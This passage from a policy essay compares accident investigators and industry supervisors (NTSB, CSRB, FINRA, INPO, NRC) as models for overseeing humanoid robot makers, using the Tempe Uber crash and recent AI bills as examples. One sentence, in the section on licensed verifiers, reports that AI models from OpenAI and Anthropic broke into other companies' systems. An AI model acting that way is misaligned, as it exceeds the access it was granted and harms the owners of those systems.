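China has since weakened its own argument by announcing, on 30 November 2026, that exporters of some advanced humanoids and robot parts will need licences from 29 December. It gave national security as the reason. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) adds that Chinese firms shipped 97% of the world's humanoids in the first three quarters of the year. Because China supplies nearly all humanoids and has just begun to restrict their export, foreign buyers have a good reason to look for other suppliers.

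### The case for inspection

A ban based on origin assumes that robots made elsewhere are safer, which nobody has shown. Britain's inspectors traced Huawei's defects to careless engineering, which can happen in any country. A hurried start-up in California could make the same mistakes as Unitree, and an intruder could exploit them in either company's robots.

The FCC's ban also leaves existing robots in place. According to Pillsbury, a law firm, the FCC will until January 2029 let already authorised models receive software updates that reduce harm to consumers. This is sensible, since owners need known flaws repaired, but it leaves open the channel that Robbins fears. An inspection centre could compare each update with the previous version and look for changes unrelated to the repair.

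Even the American Security Robotics Act relies on inspection in one place. The departments of Defense, Homeland Security, State and Justice could use a Chinese robot in the national interest if the robot could no longer exchange data with a covered foreign company and the head of the department found that it posed no cybersecurity risk. Someone would have to examine the robot to establish that it met both conditions. If such an examination is good enough for the Defense Department, a similar one could presumably be good enough for a warehouse.

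Whether a ban makes sense probably depends on where the robot works. It makes sense on a military base, where one hostile update could be disastrous and the buyer can afford an alternative. A university laboratory can keep a Chinese robot off the internet and learn a lot by taking it apart. Hospitals and warehouses fall between these cases, and there an inspected robot with restricted updates may be safer than an uninspected American one.

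None of these measures would require anyone to inspect a robot classified as domestic. Its maker decides who holds the update key, how quickly to answer researchers and where the camera images go. The maker's oversight board could start by asking to see the last message from an outside researcher and the date of the firm's reply.

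## Comparison with accident investigators and industry supervisors

An oversight board sees the failures of only one firm. If two makers' humanoids topple onto warehouse workers because both use the same faulty balance sensor, each maker's board will know about one accident and may blame bad luck. An industry-review body looks at many firms and could connect the two accidents. The United States has tried several such bodies, though none was designed for robots.

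### Four American bodies

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) works out why transport accidents happened. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974, which left it free to criticise the department's rules. Between 2022 and 2025, the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) did similar work on major hacks.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a private association of the companies that run American nuclear power stations. The companies founded it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

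| Body | Trigger | Compulsory access | Funding | Members' ties to industry | Publication | Duty to reply | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Every civil aviation accident; certain other transport accidents | Subpoenas, and entry to accident sites | Congress | The president appoints five members and the Senate confirms them | Full reports | The transportation secretary has 90 days; firms have no duty | None |
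| CSRB | A major hack, or a request from the president or the homeland security secretary | None | Homeland Security budget | Officials sat with part-time members from technology companies | Three public reports | None | None |
| FINRA | Routine examinations, complaints and trading data | Brokers must hand over records and testify | Mainly fees from brokers | Public governors outnumber industry ones | Disciplinary decisions, but few examination results | Brokers must answer | Fines, suspension, expulsion |
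| INPO | Plant visits about every two years | A condition of membership, not a legal power | Members' dues | Power company executives sit on its board | No plant ratings | Plants respond to each finding | Pressure from other members; higher insurance premiums |

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can compel evidence but can't punish anyone, so witnesses have less reason to hide their mistakes from it. Federal law also keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, but doesn't protect an oversight board's written warnings in this way. The NTSB needs companies' help, so it lets them join an investigation as "parties", which supply engineers and data but don't write the conclusions. In April 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in California because the company had released information about the crash. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw.

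FINRA has the most power over individual firms. A broker who refuses to hand over documents can lose the right to work in the industry. But in November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The ruling was preliminary, but it suggests that a private body with power to shut down robot makers would need a government agency to review its decisions.

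INPO's teams spend about two weeks at a plant and include engineers from other companies' plants. They probably see more of a company's daily work than the other three bodies do, but the public learns the least from INPO.

### The Tempe crash

The NTSB's report on Uber's crash in Tempe, Arizona, is one of the fullest public accounts of how a robotics firm's safety organisation failed. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, when it was roughly 350 feet away and travelling at about 44 miles an hour. With hard braking, it could have stopped in about 100 feet.

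But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving into the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for people who cross a road away from a crossing.

The software identified a collision as imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for a second, because engineers had built in a pause to stop the car braking at false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever the self-driving system was in control. The car therefore relied on its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to brake, but she had been looking at her phone.

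The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber. The company's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan, and a few months before the crash it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB concluded that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators badly and done too little to stop them from trusting the automation too much. It traced these failures to an inadequate safety culture. It also faulted Arizona's transportation department for weak oversight of the tests.

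An oversight board could have discovered most of these problems before the crash without reading any code, by asking who was in charge of safety and how often anyone watched the recordings. The company had no outside board that employees could write to with concerns. The Information later reported that Robbie Miller, a manager, emailed executives five days before the crash to warn that the test cars were routinely in accidents.

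The NTSB published its report in November 2019, 20 months after the crash. A firm that updates its robots every week would release more than 80 versions in that time. In three of its six recommendations, the NTSB asked Uber's division to finish the safety management system it had begun, and asked NHTSA to require companies to submit safety reports on their driverless cars and to evaluate those reports. NHTSA left the reports voluntary. In June 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and Cruise later paid $1.5 million to settle over incomplete reports under that order.

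Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber set up its advisory board on a law firm's advice, not the NTSB's. The NTSB probably contributed most by showing other developers of driverless cars, publicly and in detail, what had gone wrong at Uber.

### Why the cyber board was criticised and how it ended

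President Biden ordered the CSRB's creation in May 2021, after Russian hackers broke into government networks through software made by SolarWinds. His order required the board to review that attack first. The board instead began with a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and never reviewed the SolarWinds attack. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) said that others had already studied the attack closely. That may have been true, but the department was itself a victim, so it was poorly placed to decide that another review was unnecessary.

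Critics also objected to the board's membership. Its deputy chair, Heather Adkins, worked for Google, a competitor of Microsoft, so she stood aside when the board reviewed a hack of Microsoft's email service. Dmitri Alperovitch, who replaced her for that review, had co-founded the security company CrowdStrike, another competitor, though he had left some years earlier. A board on humanoids would face the same problem, because most people who understand the machines have worked for a company that makes them.

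The board couldn't compel anyone to provide evidence. Even so, its April 2024 report on Microsoft concluded that the company could have prevented the hack in which Chinese attackers read the email of senior American officials, and that its security culture needed an overhaul. Microsoft had cooperated, and its president accepted responsibility before Congress. A large company with government customers has strong reasons to cooperate, but a start-up that sells robots to warehouses might not reply to a board's requests for evidence.

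DHS's draft law, *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), would have given the board a basis in statute while keeping it inside the department, but Congress did not pass it. Trey Herr, a cybersecurity researcher at the Atlantic Council, asked senators to be patient with the board. Herr (2024) told them that the first American body to investigate civil aviation accidents dated from the 1920s, and that the NTSB did not reach its current form until the 1970s, after major fights over membership, size and independence.

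The CSRB had existed for less than three years when DHS dismissed its members in January 2025, along with those of its other advisory committees. The board was then reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American phone companies. Four Democratic senators asked the department to bring the board back, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*.

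The department could easily end the board's work because no statute protected it. A statute helps, but it doesn't guarantee that members keep their seats. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, although the law allows the president to remove members only for cause. The NTSB continued to operate.

### Two bills for a successor

On 18 November 2026, Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act in the House. The bill would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) links the bill's timing to a series of technology outages.

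The new board would look for the root causes of major cyber incidents, including attacks that involve AI, and recommend ways to prevent others. It would have no power to regulate or enforce, and its reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability. The bill also contains rules on access to information, protection of sensitive material and members' conflicts of interest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*.

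ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that a majority of the board would have to vote for each investigation, using published criteria. Such criteria would make it harder to skip an embarrassing case such as SolarWinds without giving a reason. But placing the board within CISA would be awkward, because CISA gives federal departments orders on how to protect their networks. If one of those departments were hacked, the board might have to decide whether CISA had given bad orders. Neither summary of the bill mentions subpoenas, and without them the new board would depend on companies' voluntary cooperation, as the old one did.

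Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced a rival bill on 24 September. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, reports that the bill also targets oversight failures at companies like OpenAI. Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations would be much closer to the NTSB. The president would appoint its five members with Senate confirmation, and they could subpoena witnesses, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. The board would have to publish its findings.

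It would also study near misses and run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting them (ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes both). Aviation has had a similar system since 1976. Pilots send reports of their own mistakes to NASA, which removes the names, and the regulator generally doesn't penalise an unintentional mistake that a pilot reports within ten days. Warehouse workers could use such a system to report near misses with robots without telling their employer.

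Markey's bill is better designed to uncover what a company would prefer to hide. In the coverage so far, it has only a Democratic sponsor, while the House bill has one from each party. Either board could plausibly investigate an intruder who took over a fleet of hospital robots, but neither would investigate a humanoid that fell on a nurse because of an ordinary software fault, since no hacking would be involved.

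### Investigating robot accidents

In *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and five colleagues propose a way to investigate such ordinary accidents. The paper covers social robots, which work close to people in places such as homes and schools. The researchers imagine that a neighbour finds an elderly woman collapsed on the floor while her care robot wanders about the room. The robot should have called for help when she stopped moving, but did not. Bruises on her legs suggest that it bumped into her. Her family would want to know whether the robot caused the fall and why it failed to raise the alarm.

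Under the proposal, every social robot would carry an "ethical black box" that records, with timestamps, what the robot sensed, what it decided and how it moved. Investigators would combine this record with interviews and an examination of the scene, and would look for causes rather than for someone to punish. Winfield and colleagues planned to test the process on staged accidents with volunteers. They argue that selling social robots without investigating their accidents would be as irresponsible as flying airliners without investigating crashes.

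The black box could show whether the robot touched the woman before or after she fell. It might not show why the robot failed to call for help, because an AI model that turns camera images directly into movements doesn't necessarily produce a reason that a recorder could store. Investigators could partly get round this by feeding the recorded images, perhaps with small changes, back into the same version of the model and seeing what movements it produced. They could do this only if the maker had kept that version, so an oversight board would need to require makers to keep it too.

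Staged accidents also can't show whether a real manufacturer would hand over its data. In the United States, no single agency could demand the data in every case. By statute, the NTSB can investigate an unusual accident only if the accident is related to the transport of people or goods. That might include a delivery robot on a pavement, but probably not a care robot in a kitchen. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates serious injuries at work, but mainly to decide whether the employer broke OSHA's safety rules. It could fine a warehouse without examining the maker's decision to launch the robot. The Consumer Product Safety Commission deals with dangerous products in homes. If the same model hurt people in a warehouse and in a home, each agency would have only part of the evidence.

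### A FINRA for AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American standards body, based on FINRA, for the most advanced AI models. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but once the process had proved effective, companies would have to go through it before deploying a model in the United States. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal.

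The plan's critics mostly want to change its details. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, consider the FINRA model reasonable but see a problem with who pays for it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their investments, and the ratings turned out to be far too generous. FINRA tries to avoid this by giving public governors a majority on its board, but these governors can develop their own conflicts of interest over time.

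Nguyen and colleagues would therefore use money from outside the industry to pay for writing the standards, have AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, and have independent institutions run the tests. This arrangement would suit robots quite well. Makers could jointly fund a laboratory with padded dummies, stairs and slippery floors, while people with no stake in sales decided how hard a robot may hit a dummy.

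They also point out that outside evaluators now see AI models only when a company agrees, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. They want companies to commit money and access together for several years, under an agreement that stops them from quietly withdrawing either. A robotics firm could use the same clause for its own oversight board. If it paid the board three years in advance and granted access to its test records for the same period, it could not keep funding the board as proof of good intentions while denying it access.

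Their other objections concern secrecy and trust. An evaluator with early access to every leading model would be an obvious target for spies, and some of its findings would be military secrets. Foreign governments may also distrust an American body that American companies pay for. These problems would be milder for robots because, although a foreign government might want to know how to hijack a humanoid, the force of its grip is not a state secret.

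The planned tests don't cover physical injury. Hassabis's thirty-day timetable would also suit robots poorly because thirty days, though short for a major AI model, is longer than many versions of robot software stay in use. Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a company's processes and its continuous monitoring rather than a single version. That advice suits robots with weekly updates even better than the models it was meant for.

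### Licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, would rely on several competing evaluators instead of one. Developers of the largest AI models would have to disclose certain facts about each model, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept reviews by independent verification organisations. The bill grew out of a long draft by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, who also sponsored the National Commission on Robotics Act. The draft had called for outside audits twice a year and penalties of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In September the bill was still waiting for a committee hearing, which Obernolte hoped to get in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

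Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue for the bill in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*. The public learned that AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems because the two developers chose to disclose it. Anthropic found its incidents only when it reviewed its records months later. Freedman and Hadfield want the government to license experts outside the AI companies to judge whether each company's safety plan keeps the risk of catastrophe acceptably low. They expect this work to become a new profession and insurers to rely on its findings.

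The argument about disclosure is strong, and it applies to robots too. Figure's employees would have known about the dented refrigerator, but the public heard of it only through a lawsuit. Some of the comparisons are weaker. An independent institution can still leave most of the checking to the manufacturer. Freedman and Hadfield write that Boeing would not be alone in deciding whether a plane with a structural problem was ready to fly, but the American aviation regulator delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of these planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

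A market of verifiers also has the same problem as rating agencies. If a robot maker can choose among five licensed verifiers, it has a reason to choose the most lenient, and each verifier has a reason to become known as easy to work with. A government office could remove most of this incentive by assigning verifiers at random, but a maker of walking robots might then get a verifier that knows little about them.

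As it stands, the bill would do little about robots. It would impose duties on companies that train the most capable models, with the lightest requirements for companies that only use other companies' AI tools. A humanoid robot maker that licensed its AI model from another company might have almost nothing to report, even though it decides how fast the robot's arms move.

The draft would also suspend state laws on how companies build AI models. The suspension would last three years unless Congress renewed it. State rules on how people use AI would stay in force. San Mateo County's permits would probably remain valid, because they concern robots working in the county, not how models are trained.

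### The nuclear comparison

Some people want controls on AI developers similar to those on nuclear power. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. A few days later he and two colleagues wrote that the world would probably need an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most advanced systems, with authority to inspect them and restrict their use.

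In the United States, a company can't build or run a nuclear reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's inspectors work permanently at each nuclear power station, and it can order a reactor to shut down. An agency with these powers over robotics firms would avoid most of the weaknesses of an oversight board, because managers couldn't ignore it, dissolve it or choose what it saw.

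Critics usually object that the NRC brought the nuclear industry to a standstill, and Reason predicted that a robotics commission would do the same to robots. The objection has some support. In 2012 the NRC approved the construction of two reactors in Georgia, its first such approval since 1978. NuScale, which develops small reactors, spent more than $500 million applying to have a design certified. Even at a hundredth of that cost, the process would take almost three years of Agility's sales at their 2025 level.

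But the NRC was not the only cause. American power companies had begun cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, before Three Mile Island, because electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected and construction costs were rising. The two reactors in Georgia took more than a decade to finish after the NRC licensed them in 2012. A regulator can also keep an industry in business by persuading the public that its products are safe.

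The better reason not to copy the NRC is that robots do a different kind of harm. One reactor can contaminate a region, so years of review before startup may be justified, whereas a humanoid can crush a hand or kill the person next to it. That risk justifies testing a humanoid before it works among people, but a firm can learn more from a trial with ten robots than from several more years of paperwork. Licences might make sense for a few uses, such as lifting patients or working in nurseries.

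INPO is a more useful example because it shows what companies can do for one another when a regulator backs them. In March 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had been criticising the plant for years, with little effect. In early 1988 its president wrote to the directors of the company that ran the plant, condemning the company's management, and the two top executives left within months. The rest of the industry cared because another serious accident anywhere could have led the public to reject every plant. The title of political scientist Joseph Rees's account, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to this shared risk.

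In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO's visits nor the NRC's permanent inspectors had caught the damage in time. American nuclear plants have become much more reliable since 1979, but INPO and the NRC both oversaw them throughout that period, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from INPO.

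### Whether the comparisons hold for robots

Accident investigators learn by comparing cases, and there are not yet many involving robots. Sanders and colleagues, in a 2024 article in *Applied Ergonomics*, searched OSHA's reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022 and found 77 robot accidents. Only 23 of them, or about three a year, involved mobile robots. The true number is higher, because roughly half of the states run their own safety programmes and do not appear in these reports. By comparison, the NTSB investigates more than a thousand civil aviation accidents every year. In many of the robot accidents, fingers were caught in fixed arms, and investigators can learn little from these about a humanoid that loses its balance.

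This is a reason to start small, but not to wait. Investigating one accident well can be very useful when thousands of robots run the same software, and the Tempe report was useful to an industry that had seen no other death of that kind. The number of cases could also grow quickly, since the fleet that Figure forecasts could injure more than a thousand people a year even after a clean early record. Until then, a board could mostly study near misses.

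INPO depends on companies caring about one another's safety, and nuclear companies have unusually strong reasons to do so. By law, if an accident costs more than a plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute. The maximum contribution is currently more than $150 million per reactor. When nuclear companies founded INPO, most were regional monopolies that didn't compete for customers, so they lost little by sharing what they knew.

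Robot makers compete directly, and a rival's accident may help them. After California suspended Cruise's permits, Waymo kept operating in San Francisco and opened its driverless taxis to everyone there in June 2024. Customers could evidently tell the two companies apart. If a humanoid kills a child, buyers of household robots may not distinguish between makers, and then every maker would suffer. But few managers will share their test results now to prevent an accident that may never happen. A government could give makers a common interest in safety by requiring each of them to pay $1 million into a fund whenever any humanoid killed someone. Each would then have a reason to ask how the others' emergency stops worked.

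Firms also need a reason to stay in an oversight association. A broker that left FINRA would generally lose the legal right to deal with the public. A nuclear company that left INPO would lose its insurer, which requires membership, and would face a worried regulator. A robot maker that left a voluntary association would lose only the right to display the association's logo. Large customers could change that by refusing to buy from non-members, and insurers could do so by requiring membership. A legal requirement would be stronger, and the FCC's example shows that the government can already keep a robot off the American market. But such a requirement would reach foreign makers only through the robots they sell in the United States, and Chinese firms ship nearly all of the world's humanoids.

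Supervisors also need standards to inspect against. FINRA's examiners have extensive rules, but the standard for walking factory robots won't be published until about 2028, and the one for home robots sets no limits on force. INPO faced a similar gap in 1980. It wrote its own criteria, sent teams to the plants and revised the criteria as it learned. Robot inspectors could do the same if they were frank about how uncertain their early judgements were. Investigating accidents, as the NTSB does, needs even less preparation, because investigators can find out why a robot fell on someone before there is an agreed limit on the rate of falls.
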